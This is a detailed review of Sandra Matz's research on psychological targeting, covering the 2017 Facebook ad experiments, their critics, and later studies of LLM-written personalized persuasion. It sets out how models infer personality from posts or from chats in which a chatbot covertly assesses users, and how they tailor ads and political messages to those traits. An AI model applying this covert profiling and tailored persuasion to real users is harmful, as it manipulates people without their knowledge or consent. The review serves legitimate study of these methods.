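# Sandra Matz's research on psychological targeting and AI-written personalized persuasion

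## What psychological targeting is, and the 2017 Facebook experiments

Sandra Matz, a computational social scientist at Columbia Business School, studies what online data reveal about people's psychology and whether a company or a campaign can use that knowledge to change people's behavior. Matz's *Curriculum Vitae* (2026) lists a doctorate in psychology from the University of Cambridge in June 2017, a post at Columbia from July of that year, and a 2025 book on the subject, *Mindmasters*. In November 2017 she and three co-authors published three advertising experiments that had reached about 3.7 million people, mostly on Facebook. Other researchers soon disputed how much those experiments prove.

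Psychological targeting means inferring people's psychological traits, usually from their digital footprints, and fitting messages to those traits in order to influence them. A digital footprint is a record of online or device activity, such as a Like, a post or a purchase. Older methods include demographic targeting, which uses facts such as age, sex and place of residence, and behavioural targeting, which uses past actions, so that a person who looked at running shoes yesterday sees ads for running shoes today. Psychological targeting may start from the same records, but the advertiser uses them to estimate a person's traits and fits the ad's words and pictures to them. Two women of the same age, in the same town, who are equally interested in face cream could then see different ads for the same product. Matz (2023), in *What Psychological Targeting Can Do*, recommends the practice to businesses,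 especially for winning new customers, and rejects the idea that it amounts to brainwashing.

The traits usually come from the Big Five, the standard personality model, which describes a person by five scores. Openness is curiosity and a preference for the new over the conventional. Conscientiousness is orderliness and self-discipline. Extraversion is the tendency to seek company and stimulation. Agreeableness is warmth and readiness to cooperate, and neuroticism is proneness to worry and low mood. Each score lies on a continuous scale with most people near the middle, so "introvert" and "extravert" are shorthand for the lower and upper parts of one scale.

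In psychological targeting, an advertiser first finds out where people stand on a trait, then writes a message to appeal to people at that level. Psychologists had already tried the second step in the laboratory. In one experiment, people liked a mobile phone ad more, and were more willing to buy the phone, when the text suited their personality. But those studies were small and measured personality with questionnaires, which advertisers can't ask millions of strangers to fill in before showing them an ad.

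### Reading a trait from a Like

In *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion*, Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2017) used questionnaire answers that other people had already given, instead of testing the people they targeted. The answers came from myPersonality, a Facebook app that collected data from 2007 to 2012. Its users took genuine psychometric tests, including a 100-item Big Five questionnaire, and received their results immediately. They could also let the app record their Facebook profiles, which included their Likes, the pages and topics in which they had declared an interest. The resulting database held both personality scores and Likes for a very large number of people.

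For each Like, such as "Lady Gaga", the researchers averaged the extraversion scores of everyone in the sample who had chosen it. Starting from 65,536 Likes, they kept those that had at least 400 followers in the data and whose followers were close to average on the other four traits. Without the second filter, an "extraverted" Like might also have picked out unusually agreeable or unusually anxious people. They then took the most introverted and most extraverted Likes that Facebook offered to advertisers at the time. "Stargate" and "Computers" stood for introversion, and "Making People Laugh" for extraversion. They made similar lists for openness, with "Philosophy" at the high end and "Farm Town", a farming game, at the low end.

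The researchers then entered these Likes in the interest field of Facebook's advertising page. The audience included anyone associated with at least one of them. Facebook's tool combined interests with "or", not "and", so the researchers inferred each person's personality from a single Like. They never learned who these people were, because Facebook reported only totals for each group.

A single Like is a weak signal of personality, and the introverted audience was only mildly introverted. The Likes on the extraverted list averaged 0.54 standard deviations above the mean for extraversion, while those on the introverted list averaged only 0.20 below it. If the scores follow a bell curve, the typical person with an extraverted Like is near the 71st percentile of extraversion, and the typical person with an introverted Like is near the 42nd. The openness lists were further apart, at 0.59 above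 and 0.50 below. Matz and colleagues conclude that their results are a conservative estimate, since a profile built from someone's full history would sort people more accurately. That follows only if the trait itself explains the results. People who like "Stargate" may differ from people who like "Making People Laugh" in many ways besides extraversion, and an ad can suit their tastes for reasons that have little to do with that trait.

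A like can also become a less reliable sign of personality over time. The paper suggests that liking *Game of Thrones* may have been a good sign of introversion when the series first appeared in 2011, but would have become a weaker one as the series found a mass audience. An advertiser would have to keep updating the lists.

### The three experiments

The first experiment advertised a British beauty retailer to women aged 18 to 40. Designers made five ads for introverts and five for extraverts. Pacific Standard's *How We Give Online Advertisers the Tools to Manipulate Us* quotes taglines such as "Beauty doesn't have to shout" for introverts and "Love the spotlight" for extraverts. A panel of 38 women, 16 of them postgraduates in psychology, rated the two sets, and both the postgraduates and the other women clearly saw the intended difference. Each kind of ad ran to each kind of audience for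 seven days, giving two combinations that matched the ad to the audience and two that paired it with the opposite trait.

The campaign reached 3,129,993 people and led to 10,346 clicks and 390 purchases. The odds of a purchase were 1.54 times as high with a matched ad as with a mismatched one. Because purchases were so rare, this odds ratio is practically the same as the ratio of the two purchase rates. Matched ads reached 1,576,505 people and led to 238 purchases, or 15.1 per 100,000. Mismatched ads reached 1,553,488 people and led to 152 purchases, or 9.8 per 100,000. The rate was about half again as high with matched ads, a difference of about five purchases per 100,000 people reached.

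Five in 100,000 is tiny as a measure of any one woman's susceptibility, but it can still be worth having for an advertiser. Based on the paper's cost figures, the ads cost about £3,800 in total, or roughly £8 per purchase when the ad matched and £12.70 when it did not.

Matching made no difference to clicks, with about 0.33% of people clicking on both matched and mismatched ads. The difference in purchases arose entirely after the click. Of the people who clicked on a matched ad, 4.6% went on to buy something, compared with 3.0% of those who clicked on a mismatched one.

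The second experiment promoted a crossword app in the United States for twelve days, with one ad for people high in openness and one for people low in it. It reached 84,176 people and produced 1,130 clicks and 500 installs. This time matching increased both clicks and installs. People who saw an ad matched to their level of openness were 1.38 times as likely to click and 1.31 times as likely to install the app. The increase in installs came from people low in openness, who installed the app more than twice as often when the ad matched. People high in openness installed it slightly more often when the ad did not match, but that difference was well within the range of chance.

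The third had a different design. A company that made a bubble-shooting puzzle game already had its audience, American women of 35 and over who were connected with similar games. Matz and colleagues looked those games up in the myPersonality data and found that their followers leaned towards introversion, by a quarter of a standard deviation. They kept the company's picture and tested two texts. The standard one began "Ready? FIRE!" and promised intense action. The tailored one asked, "Phew! Hard day? How about a puzzle to wind down with?" Of the 534,250 people reached, those who got the tailored text had 1.30 times the odds of clicking and 1.15 times the odds of installing the game. In absolute terms that is 374 installs per 100,000 against 324. (The paper's text and its table disagree on the total number of clicks, 3,173 against 3,367; the separate entries in the table add up to the larger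 number.)

The table below gives the paper's counts for each audience, with rates worked out from them.

| Product and audience | Ad | People reached | Purchases or installs | Per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty retailer, introverted | matched | 762,197 | 121 | 15.9 |
| Beauty retailer, introverted | mismatched | 762,218 | 62 | 8.1 |
| Beauty retailer, extraverted | matched | 814,308 | 117 | 14.4 |
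| Beauty retailer, extraverted | mismatched | 791,270 | 90 | 11.4 |
| Crossword app, low openness | matched | 18,210 | 174 | 956 |
| Crossword app, low openness | mismatched | 8,926 | 37 | 415 |
| Crossword app, high openness | matched | 29,277 | 140 | 478 |
| Crossword app, high openness | mismatched | 27,763 | 149 | 537 |
| Puzzle game, introverted | tailored | 209,480 | 784 | 374 |
| Puzzle game, introverted | standard | 324,770 | 1,053 | 324 |

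The effect of matching seems to have varied more between audiences than the overall results suggest. Introverts bought from the beauty retailer nearly twice as often after a matched ad. Among extraverts the gap was 117 purchases against 90, and a gap that large would occur by chance alone about one time in ten. Of the four audiences in the first two experiments, two responded strongly to matching, one perhaps a little, and one not at all.

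### Who decided which people saw which ad

In a letter to the journal, Eckles, Gordon and Johnson (2018) argued that the three studies lack random assignment, which lets an experiment establish a cause. The researchers chose the audiences and wrote the ads, but Facebook chose which members of each audience saw each ad, and it does not choose at random. Marketing scholars Braun and Schwartz (2024) explain that the platform usually estimates how relevant each ad is to each user, partly by predicting how the user will respond, so different ads go to different mixes of people. They call this divergent delivery.

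Divergent delivery can make the worse ad look better. Suppose an audience contains keen shoppers and reluctant ones. Ad A produces 20 purchases per 100,000 among the keen and 5 among the reluctant, while ad B produces 18 and 4. If the platform shows A to four reluctant shoppers for every keen one, and B to four keen shoppers for every reluctant one, the advertiser's report will credit A with 8 purchases per 100,000 and B with about 15, even though A does slightly better with both groups. Braun and Schwartz (2021), in *The A/B Test Deception*, show when such reversals occur and why the advertiser cannot detect them from the totals. They use the 2017 paper as one of their cases, noting that the ages and genders of the people reached varied from ad to ad.

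The ranges of uncertainty in the 2017 paper allow a rough estimate of how much bias it would take to explain the results. For purchases and installs, the odds ratios could be as low as 1.25 in the first experiment, 1.09 in the second and 1.05 in the third, so a bias of about 25%, 9% or 5%, respectively, would be enough to leave a result that chance could explain. To account entirely for the central estimates, the bias would have to be about 54%, 31% and 15%.

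In *Reply to Eckles et al.* (2018), Matz and her co-authors agreed that optimization algorithms can threaten the validity of field studies, but thought it unlikely that this explained the pattern they had found. The design of the first two experiments gives their reply some support. Each ad went to both audiences, so a better ad, or an audience readier to spend, would have raised one matched and one mismatched figure alike, and the advantage would largely have cancelled out. To produce a false matching effect, Facebook's system would have had to find likelier buyers specifically for the matched ads. The results also held when the researchers controlled for age in the first experiment, and for age and gender in the second.

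But a system that scores every pairing of user and ad can do that kind of selective search, and age and gender are a small part of the data it has. Braun and Schwartz point out that targeting relies mainly on information the advertiser never sees, which rules out the usual statistical corrections. The crossword campaign shows how uneven delivery could be. Among people low in openness, the matched ad reached 18,210 and the mismatched one 8,926, though uneven spending probably accounts for most of that gap. The puzzle game experiment is the most vulnerable to biased delivery because it had one audience and two ads, so the bias can't cancel out across audiences. It would also take the least bias to produce its result.

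The exchange established that the 2017 studies did not randomly assign people to ads, so the published ranges understate the uncertainty in their effect sizes. Whether the effect is real remains unsettled. The studies could even have underestimated it, if Facebook showed the extraverted ad to the most outgoing members of the introverted audience and so made the mismatch milder than it looks. Group totals are not enough to distinguish these possibilities.

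The difficulty persists with newer tools. The American Marketing Association's *Can You Trust Your Ad Data?* (2025) summarizes Braun and Schwartz's published study, which argues that platforms have little incentive to let advertisers separate the effect of an ad's content from the effect of the targeting algorithm. Facebook does offer tests that withhold an ad from a random part of its intended audience, but these compare one ad with no ad and do not make the audiences of two different ads alike. The Marketing Science Institute's *Does "Divergent Delivery" Compromise A/B Creative Tests?* reports that careful configuration of a campaign can largely mitigate the problem. Yet in a field study on another subject, *Ad-based social media interventions increase belief accuracy and generate pro-social opinions* (2026), the researchers' checks suggested that Meta's ad manager had not distributed their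 ads at random.

### Compared with what, and counted how

Sharp, Danenberg and Bellman (2018) raised two different objections in the same journal. One was that the first two experiments compared the matched ad with an ad written for the opposite kind of person, which no sensible advertiser would run on purpose. If a loud ad puts introverts off, the measured gap includes the harm from the wrong ad as well as any benefit from the right one, and the two can't be separated using the data. Whether tailored ads beat good generic ads is a larger question with its own body of research.

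Only the third experiment used a non-tailored ad as its comparison, and its result was the smallest. The paper's abstract reports up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases than "mismatching or un-personalized counterparts", but both figures come from the mismatched comparisons. Against the game company's standard text, the gain was about 30% in clicks and 15% in installs. That text was hardly neutral for an introverted audience, since it included the word "FIRE!", and the 22 students who rated the two versions found the tailored one more introverted. Because the experiment had no extraverted audience, the gentler text may also have been just better copy. Matz and colleagues cite supplementary analyses to argue that general appeal was not the whole explanation.

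The other objection is to counting purchases instead of clicks. The beauty campaign showed no effect on clicks. *Advertising Got Micropersonal*, an article from the Ehrenberg-Bass Institute, where Sharp directs research, points out that the campaign's highest click rate came from introverts who were shown an extraverted ad. This is correct, but the margin was 0.01 percentage points. The article also argues that narrowly targeted campaigns look profitable because they reach people who were likely to buy anyway. The 2017 paper cannot rule this out because none of its experiments included a group that saw no ad. Its return-on-investment figures count every purchase as caused by the ads.

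Matz and her co-authors replied to Sharp's group in *Psychological targeting produces robust effects*. They have the better case on the choice of outcome, because a retailer wants sales, not clicks that lead to nothing. The crossword and puzzle campaigns also found gains in both clicks and installs, so the method does not depend on picking one measure over the other. But 390 purchases among three million people are too few for a precise estimate, and the lack of an effect on clicks leaves it unclear how the matched ads worked. They may have drawn in women who felt that the shop was for them, or Facebook may equally have delivered them to women who were readier to buy. Sharp's group are right about the choice of comparison in two of the three experiments.

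Researchers can remove the influence of a platform's delivery algorithm by deciding for themselves who sees which ad. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (2025) took this approach, drawing on 1,552 political messages that had run on Facebook in Britain between December 2019 and December 2021. A language model predicted from each text how well it would appeal to people high or low in openness. In a pilot with 565 participants, everyone saw five ads targeted to their personality and five that were not, and half of the participants also got a pop-up warning before the targeted ones. The warning did not significantly reduce how persuasive those ads were, and three larger studies then tested the same question. The setting was less realistic than in the beauty campaign, because these participants read ads at a study's request, whereas the women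 in the campaign saw them while browsing Facebook and made 390 purchases with their own money.

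## The 2024 studies of messages written by ChatGPT

Human designers wrote the ads in the 2017 experiments, which kept the number of versions small. A large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on large amounts of text to produce text, can write a new version for every recipient at almost no cost. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) tested whether messages written by ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, appeal to the people they target. They argue that LLMs "close the loop" of psychological targeting, because software could already estimate people's traits from their digital footprints and ChatGPT could now write the matching messages.

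### Inferring traits from posts and chats

An LLM can also estimate people's personality traits. In *Large language models can infer psychological dispositions of social media users*, Peters and Matz (2024) sampled 1,000 users of myPersonality, the app that supplied the Likes data for the 2017 experiments. They gave each user's latest 200 Facebook posts to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two of the models behind ChatGPT, and asked for a score from 1 to 5 on each Big Five trait, without training the models for the task. Averaged over the two models and five traits, the scores had a modest correlation of 0.29 with the users' own questionnaire results, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. If the scores follow a bell curve, a model this accurate would rank two random users correctly on a trait about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

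Other methods aren't much better. The paper's preprint, Peters and Matz (2023), cites an average correlation of 0.37 for a model that other researchers had trained to infer personality from posts. For 68 of the users, Facebook friends had filled in a short questionnaire about them, and the friends' answers correlated with the users' own at only 0.30. The posts were more than a decade old and came mostly from young people. On several traits, the models' scores were less accurate for men than for women.

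A chatbot can also learn about people's personalities by asking them questions. In *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions*, Peters, Cerf and Matz (2024) had 566 Americans each send 15 messages to a GPT-4 chatbot and then take a personality test. The chatbot's estimates correlated with the test at 0.44 on average when it was instructed to work out the user's personality without revealing that it was doing so, 0.22 when it was instructed only to get to know the user, and 0.12 when it acted as an ordinary "helpful assistant". In the last case, the correlations for most traits could be due to chance. Users found the conversation about as pleasant when the chatbot was secretly assessing them as when it wasn't. They were chatting because the study asked them to, and Peters and colleagues suspect that people who bring real problems to a chatbot would reveal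 more.

Newer models have not clearly improved on these figures. Marengo, Montag and Settanni (2025), in *Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models*, gave two years of posts by 1,214 Italian Facebook users to GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. Even after they averaged over both models and both years, the correlations with the users' personality test scores ranged from 0.18 to 0.31. However, the test had only two questions per trait, and an imprecise test limits the correlation any model can reach.

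### Which ad people prefer

Matz and colleagues generated the tailored messages with one-line prompts. "Write an iPhone ad for someone who is reserved and quiet" produced an ad for a phone that "won't draw attention to itself". The ad for someone extraverted and enthusiastic ended with "let's party!"

In Study 1a, 120 people compared pairs of iPhone ads. Each pair had one ad written for people high in a personality trait and one for people low in it, and participants marked on an 11-point scale which ad worked better for them. The researchers left out neuroticism because a calm message tends to appeal to anxious and calm people alike. They report standardized coefficients, which show how many standard deviations preference shifts when the trait rises by one standard deviation. The coefficient was 0.40 for extraversion, 0.36 for openness and 0.29 for conscientiousness. For agreeableness it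 was -0.17, which was opposite to the predicted direction but not statistically significant. The researchers suggest that agreeable people may respond more readily to persuasion of any kind, and note that none of the messages mentioned altruism or harmony.

The ads in a pair often differed in more than tone. The ad for people high in openness highlighted the iPhone 11 Pro's camera, while its counterpart advertised a phone that "won't break the bank". Choosing which selling point to stress is a normal part of tailoring, but the ad for disorganized people promoted a reminder app instead of a phone, so the conscientiousness result partly reflects a difference in product.

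Study 1b repeated the test with 471 people and found smaller effects: 0.29 for extraversion, 0.20 for conscientiousness, 0.16 for openness and none for agreeableness. It also tested the effect of disclosure. One group learned that an AI had written the ads, a second also learned that the AI had tailored them to different personalities, and a third learned neither. The gain from matching the message to the trait did not differ detectably between the groups.

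This is weak evidence that disclosure makes no difference. The groups had between 141 and 176 people each, so the estimates are imprecise. For extraversion, the effect was 0.33 in the group that was told nothing, and full disclosure could have lowered it by as much as 0.28 or raised it by as much as 0.17. The tailoring was also obvious from the ads themselves, so a notice about it gave participants little new information. One ad called the iPhone "perfect for extraverted, enthusiastic people like you", and all 20 students in a pre-test correctly named the trait it was aimed at.

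Study 2 widened the range of messages and traits, with 192 people. The Big Five results for Nike sneaker ads were weaker than for iPhones, at 0.19 for both openness and extraversion and nothing reliable for conscientiousness or agreeableness. Messages encouraging exercise were tailored to regulatory focus, which is whether a person pursues goals mainly by seeking gains (promotion focus) or by avoiding losses (prevention focus). The effect there was 0.12, too small to tell from chance in a sample of this size. (The supplement prints each exercise message under the other's prompt. This is probably a slip in the table, since all 20 students recognized the intended focus of both.)

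The third set of messages consisted of short speeches for climate action, each built on one of five moral foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. According to one theory, people draw on these concerns to varying degrees when they judge right and wrong. Participants divided 100 points among the five speeches according to how persuasive they found them. People who cared more about fairness gave more points to the fairness speech (0.25), and the same held for authority (0.22) and loyalty (0.17), but not for care or purity. Political leaning served as a proxy for these concerns, with liberals favouring the care and fairness speeches (0.22).

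The differences in the speeches' general appeal were larger than these matching effects. On average, the purity speech received 26 points and the fairness speech 18. People one standard deviation above average in concern for fairness gave the fairness speech only about three points more than its average, so the purity speech would probably still have been the better choice for them.

### From ratings to money

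All these answers measure perceived persuasiveness, which is how persuasive people say a message is. This can differ from the message's actual effect on them. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), a study of persuasion by LLMs, cites experiments on charitable giving in which a chatbot's emotional language and apparent personality changed people's trust and empathy without consistently changing their donations.

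To get closer to behaviour, Matz and colleagues asked people how much they would spend or donate. In Study 3a, 192 people saw four iPhone ads one at a time, each written for people high in a different trait, and named a price of up to $1,000 for the phone. For each standard deviation of extraversion, people offered $33 more after the extraverted ad, adjusting for their offers after the other ads. The increase for openness was $19, which could be due to chance. In Study 3b, 196 people read the climate speeches and said how much, up to $100, they would donate to the politician giving each one. For each standard deviation of liberalism, donations after the speeches on care and fairness rose by about $2 relative to the other three.

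Participants in both studies saw several versions of the same message, so they could compare them and perhaps guess the purpose. In Study 3c, the researchers prevented this by showing each of 320 people only one iPhone ad, extraverted or introverted, and one speech, on fairness or loyalty. They registered their plan in advance and departed from it only by using the full political scale, because the sample leaned too far left to divide well into liberals and conservatives. People still rated matched messages as more persuasive, with effects of 0.25 for the phone and 0.23 for the speech.

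The design that best isolated the message's effect found a gain in ratings but no detectable gain in willingness to pay, where the effects were 0.04 and 0.08 and neither differed reliably from zero. The study doesn't rule out a real effect on spending. For the phone, the range of uncertainty runs from about $49 less to $70 more per standard deviation of extraversion, which includes the $33 from Study 3a. Matz and colleagues suggest that detecting such effects may take larger samples or repeated exposure.

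### An ad for each person

Study 4 came closest to how a company might use the technology. Six to nine months after Studies 3a to 3c, the researchers invited the same participants back, and 297 gave usable answers. Since these people had already taken a personality test, ChatGPT could write ads for each of them in advance. The researchers based each person's ads on whichever of openness, conscientiousness and extraversion was furthest from the middle. Someone at the 40th percentile for openness, the 70th for extraversion and the 15th for conscientiousness would get ads for a person low in conscientiousness. Everyone rated a tailored and a generic ad for a weekend in Rome, then did the same for Nike sneakers. The prompts for the generic ads described no recipient.

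People whose first Rome ad was tailored said they would pay $117 more for the trip than people whose first ad was generic, but this estimate is imprecise, with a range of roughly $5 to $228. Comparing each person's two answers gives a more precise estimate of $58, with a range of about $23 to $94. On average, people were willing to pay $916 after the tailored ad and about $858 after the generic one, a 7% increase. For the sneakers, the increases were $5 by the first method and $2 by the second, and neither was statistically significant.

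Matz and colleagues suggest that a trip offers more to tailor than a shoe does, and that people care more about fit when a purchase is expensive. But the prompts for the two products also differed. The Rome prompt named the trait ("scores low on the Big Five personality trait of Conscientiousness"), while the sneaker prompt described the person ("disorganized and careless"). Rome also always came first. Any of these differences could explain the result.

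Another limitation of the Rome result is that no participant saw an ad that ChatGPT had tailored to somebody else. A prompt that describes a particular traveller may lead the model to write a more specific and vivid ad, which could please readers of any personality. Showing some participants another person's tailored ad would have separated the benefit of matching an ad to the reader's personality from the benefit of a better-written ad.

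### Twenty significant results out of 33

The researchers counted 33 effects, of which 30 were in the expected direction and 20 were statistically significant, though the individual results in the paper add up to 21 significant effects. If tailoring did nothing, one or two of the 33 would reach significance by chance, so chance is very unlikely to explain the whole set. The table below sorts the effects by study and by measure.

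| Study | People | Messages | Compared with | Significant: preferences and ratings | Significant: willingness to pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 120 | iPhone ads | ad for the opposite trait | 3 of 4 | not measured |
| 1b | 471 | iPhone ads | ad for the opposite trait | 3 of 4 | not measured |
| 2 | 192 | sneakers, exercise, climate | message for the opposite trait or another value | 6 of 11 | not measured |
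| 3a | 192 | iPhone ads | ads for other traits | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| 3b | 196 | climate speeches | speeches for other values | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| 3c | 320 | iPhone ads, climate speeches | message for the opposite trait or another value | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| 4 | 297 | Rome trip, sneakers | generic ad (first ad rated) | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |

The personalized messages succeeded in 18 of 26 tests of preferences and ratings, but in only 3 of 7 tests of willingness to pay. None of the studies recorded a purchase or a vote, or measured opinions both before and after a message. In this respect, the 2024 evidence is weaker than the evidence from the 2017 beauty campaign, in which women spent their own money.

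The count is also weak evidence of how often tailoring would work on a new trait. Study 3a analysed only openness and extraversion because those traits had already shown robust effects, and Study 3c used fairness and loyalty, the two moral foundations that had accounted for most of the effect in Study 3b. Choosing traits this way is a sensible check on earlier findings, but it raises the success rate. The 33 effects aren't independent either, since the same people often contributed data to several of them. The abstract reports 1,788 participants but counts the 297 people in Study 4 twice, so at most 1,491 different people took part.

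According to the abstract, the personalized messages had significantly more influence than "non-personalized messages". Only Study 4 made that comparison, and both of its significant results concern the trip to Rome. The other studies compared personalized messages with messages written for another kind of person. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot tell from their data whether matched messages help or mismatched ones hurt. Critics had raised the same problem about the 2017 experiments.

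### Better models, poorer data

Matz and colleagues consider their estimates conservative because they used early models (GPT-3 for the iPhone ads and GPT-3.5 for the rest) and minimal prompts. The messages were also text without pictures, and each addressed a single trait. When the researchers gave ChatGPT several traits at once, it wrote one sentence for each instead of blending them.

Some of these limits no longer apply. OpenAI has replaced both models with much more capable ones, and later models accept far more information about a person. Peters and Matz had to enter posts in batches of 20, while Marengo and colleagues could put a year of someone's posts into one prompt. Researchers have also begun to build personality into more personal kinds of message. In *Personality as Relational Infrastructure* (2026), GPT-4o wrote messages about exercise for 90 people, using whatever Big Five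 information the prompt supplied.

A better model doesn't necessarily produce a larger matching effect, because the effect is the difference in persuasiveness between matched and generic ads, and a better model improves both. The 2024 experiments included no human-written messages, so they don't show whether ChatGPT tailors ads better than a copywriter does. *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025) made that comparison with one-line phone ads.

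The 2024 estimates were generous in one respect, because the participants had filled in a 30-item personality questionnaire and the researchers therefore knew their traits far better than an advertiser would. None of the experiments had an LLM both infer people's traits and write messages to match them, and the errors of those two steps would compound. In Study 1b, a standard deviation of measured extraversion shifted preferences by 0.29. GPT-4's estimates of extraversion from Facebook posts correlated with people's own scores at 0.32. If the model's errors are unrelated to people's taste in ads, a standard deviation of inferred extraversion would shift preferences by 0.29 times 0.32, or about 0.09. The same calculation gives about 0.16 for a chatbot that has spent 15 messages probing the user's personality, and 0.03 for one that has only been answering questions.

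## Whether a tailored message beats a good general one

The measured value of a tailored message depends on what researchers compare it with. In an invented example, a message written for the opposite kind of person moves opinion 3 points, a generic message moves it 5 and a matched message moves it 5.5. The matched message then has a gain of 2.5 points over the mismatched one, 0.5 over the generic one and 5.5 over no message at all. A campaign can use only the 0.5 to judge whether personal data are worth collecting, because without such data it would send everyone its best general message.

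A tailored message can do much better than a good general one only if people differ in which message moves them most and the sender knows which message works best on each person. People may not differ that much. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) cites a body of earlier research suggesting that a persuasive political message sways people of all kinds in broadly similar ways.

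### Poorly fitting ads and human opponents

Several of the studies that people cite in favour of tailoring did not compare it with a generic message. Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, report that political ads tailored to personality work better than non-personalized ones. In tests with 440 and then 804 people, participants rated how persuasive they found each ad, and the researchers scored how closely the ad's appeal to openness matched the participant's own openness. The result therefore shows that people find better-fitting ads more persuasive than worse-fitting ones, not that the ads changed their opinions.

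*LLM-Generated Ads* compared how different readers rated the same ad. Four hundred Americans each rated one phone ad on five-point scales. Readers high in openness gave GPT-3.5's ad for open people 4.14, while other readers gave it 3.71. The model's ad for neurotic people did no better with its intended readers (3.84) than with everyone else (4.00). The gain for openness is hard to interpret, because open people may simply be more interested in new phones.

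Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had people debate either GPT-4 or another person. In some debates the opponent received demographic details about the participant. GPT-4 with those details was more persuasive than human debaters in about two-thirds of the cases where the two differed, but that comparison combines the benefit of tailoring with GPT-4's general skill as a debater. Without the details, GPT-4's lead over people was smaller and not statistically significant. This suggests that tailoring helped, but a significant result and a non-significant one can easily differ by chance. The direct test is to compare GPT-4 with the details against GPT-4 without them.

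### Against a generic message

Hackenburg and Margetts compared matched, mismatched and generic messages in one experiment with 8,587 Americans. Each participant reported ten facts, including age, religion, occupation and party. In the matched condition, GPT-4 received one to nine of these facts and wrote a roughly 200-word argument for that person. In the mismatched condition it received false facts, and in the generic condition it received none. A control group read nothing. Everyone then answered five questions about one of four policy positions. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of message moved opinion relative to the control group.

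| Issue | Mismatched | Generic | Matched | Matched minus generic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.03 | 6.37 | 8.02 | +1.65 |
| China sanctions | 4.21 | 11.94 | 7.29 | −4.65 |
| NATO support | 0.96 | 8.37 | 5.62 | −2.75 |
| Renewable energy | 0.14 | 1.07 | 0.41 | −0.66 |
| Average, weighted by precision | 3.12 | 6.20 | 4.83 | −1.37 |

On NATO, the matched message beat the mismatched one by 4.7 points but lost to the generic one by 2.8, and both differences were statistically significant. A researcher who had left out the generic message would have reported that microtargeting worked.

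The matched message was 1.4 points less effective than the generic one on average across the four issues, a gap that chance could explain. The reported p-value implies a plausible range from about 3.6 points worse than generic to 0.8 points better. The mismatched message was half as effective as the generic one, which supports the 2018 criticism that experiments with mismatched ads partly measure the harm done by the wrong ad.

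More data did not clearly help either. Each additional fact changed the effect by an estimated 0.13 points, not distinguishable from zero. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest three possible reasons for the overall result. The best arguments for a policy may depend little on who is reading. GPT-4 may have represented particular groups' views inaccurately. Or its messages may have stereotyped each group, putting off the many members who don't fit the stereotype.

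In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025), Argyle, Busby and colleagues also compared tailored and generic messages from GPT-4. They ran one experiment on immigration with 1,862 Americans and another on school teaching with 1,819, and in both the AI argued against the participant's view. Some people read a generic message, others read one tailored to their demographic and political characteristics, and two other groups had a six-turn conversation with the model. Most treatments moved attitudes by 2.5 to 4 points, and tailored messages had no clear advantage.

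The study could have missed a difference of 1 to 1.5 points. Compared with a total effect of 2.5 to 4 points, that would be an improvement of a quarter or more, which would be useful to a campaign. The tailoring may also have been limited. When Argyle and colleagues had another model summarize the core argument of each text, the arguments overlapped strongly across all the conditions. GPT-4 had changed the presentation for each reader but mostly made the same case. They treat this as a strength of the design, because it separates customization from the quality of the argument. But it also means the experiment did not test choosing a different argument for each reader, which is one of the main ways a skilled persuader uses personal knowledge.

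Both experiments used GPT-4, which is now several generations old. In 2025 Hackenburg and a larger team published *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* in *Science*, a study that used conversations with newer models. Personalization again made the models only slightly more persuasive, and it helped less than training a model to persuade or prompting it well.

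The evidence on donations is mixed. Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, showed each participant six short posts from cancer charities and let them divide a ten-cent bonus among the charities and themselves. GPT-4.5 wrote three of the posts and people wrote the other three. Each set included a generic post, one tailored to the reader's age, sex, politics and religiosity, and one tailored to a different kind of reader. In Study 1, with 658 people, tailored posts raised no more than generic ones, and posts tailored to the wrong reader raised less. In Study 2, with 642 people, tailored posts received an average of 13.7% of the bonus and generic posts 11.1%, a statistically significant difference of about a quarter of a cent.

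Tailored posts drew more donations in Study 2, but the study doesn't show that AI tailoring in particular works. The researchers reused GPT-4.5's posts from Study 1 and replaced only the human-written ones. The new writers were ordinary Americans who wrote their tailored posts for people like themselves, with a cash prize for the most effective. Tailoring raised likes for the human posts but not for GPT-4.5's, and readers rated GPT-4.5's tailored and generic posts as equally persuasive, at 4.93 and 4.94 out of 7. The gain in donations did not differ detectably between human and AI posts, so it is unclear which of them produced it. Because all six posts competed for the same ten cents, the study shows how people divided a small sum but not whether tailoring would increase what a charity raises overall.

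### "When", not "if"

Matz disagreed with the conclusion that many readers drew from Hackenburg and Margetts. She and Jacob Teeny, a marketing professor at Northwestern's Kellogg School of Management and a co-author of the 2024 ChatGPT studies, wrote a letter to *PNAS*, which had published the experiment. They wrote in its title that researchers "need to understand 'When' not 'If'" generative AI can enhance personalized persuasion. They argued that GPT-4 had not personalized the messages enough, and that a null result was to be expected from tailoring to "simple sociodemographics" rather than the "rich psychological characteristics" in their own research.

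Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, agreed that one experiment could not show that AI tailoring never works, and denied having said so. They had warned in their original paper that an advantage might appear with other models or methods. They also accepted that the messages were only slightly personalized. But they called the argument about demographics puzzling, because decades of political science link party, race, age and gender to how people vote and which messages they accept. Campaigns hold such data but rarely have voters' personality scores. Hackenburg and Margetts added that they had measured attitude change, unlike several of the studies cited against them.

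Teeny and Matz have a good case that the messages were only weakly personalized. People who read a matched message were only about four percentage points more likely than readers of the generic one to say that it would persuade someone somewhat similar to themselves. This may be partly because GPT-4 was prompted to use the personal facts without mentioning them. A real campaign would probably give the same instruction, though, so the weak tailoring may be realistic.

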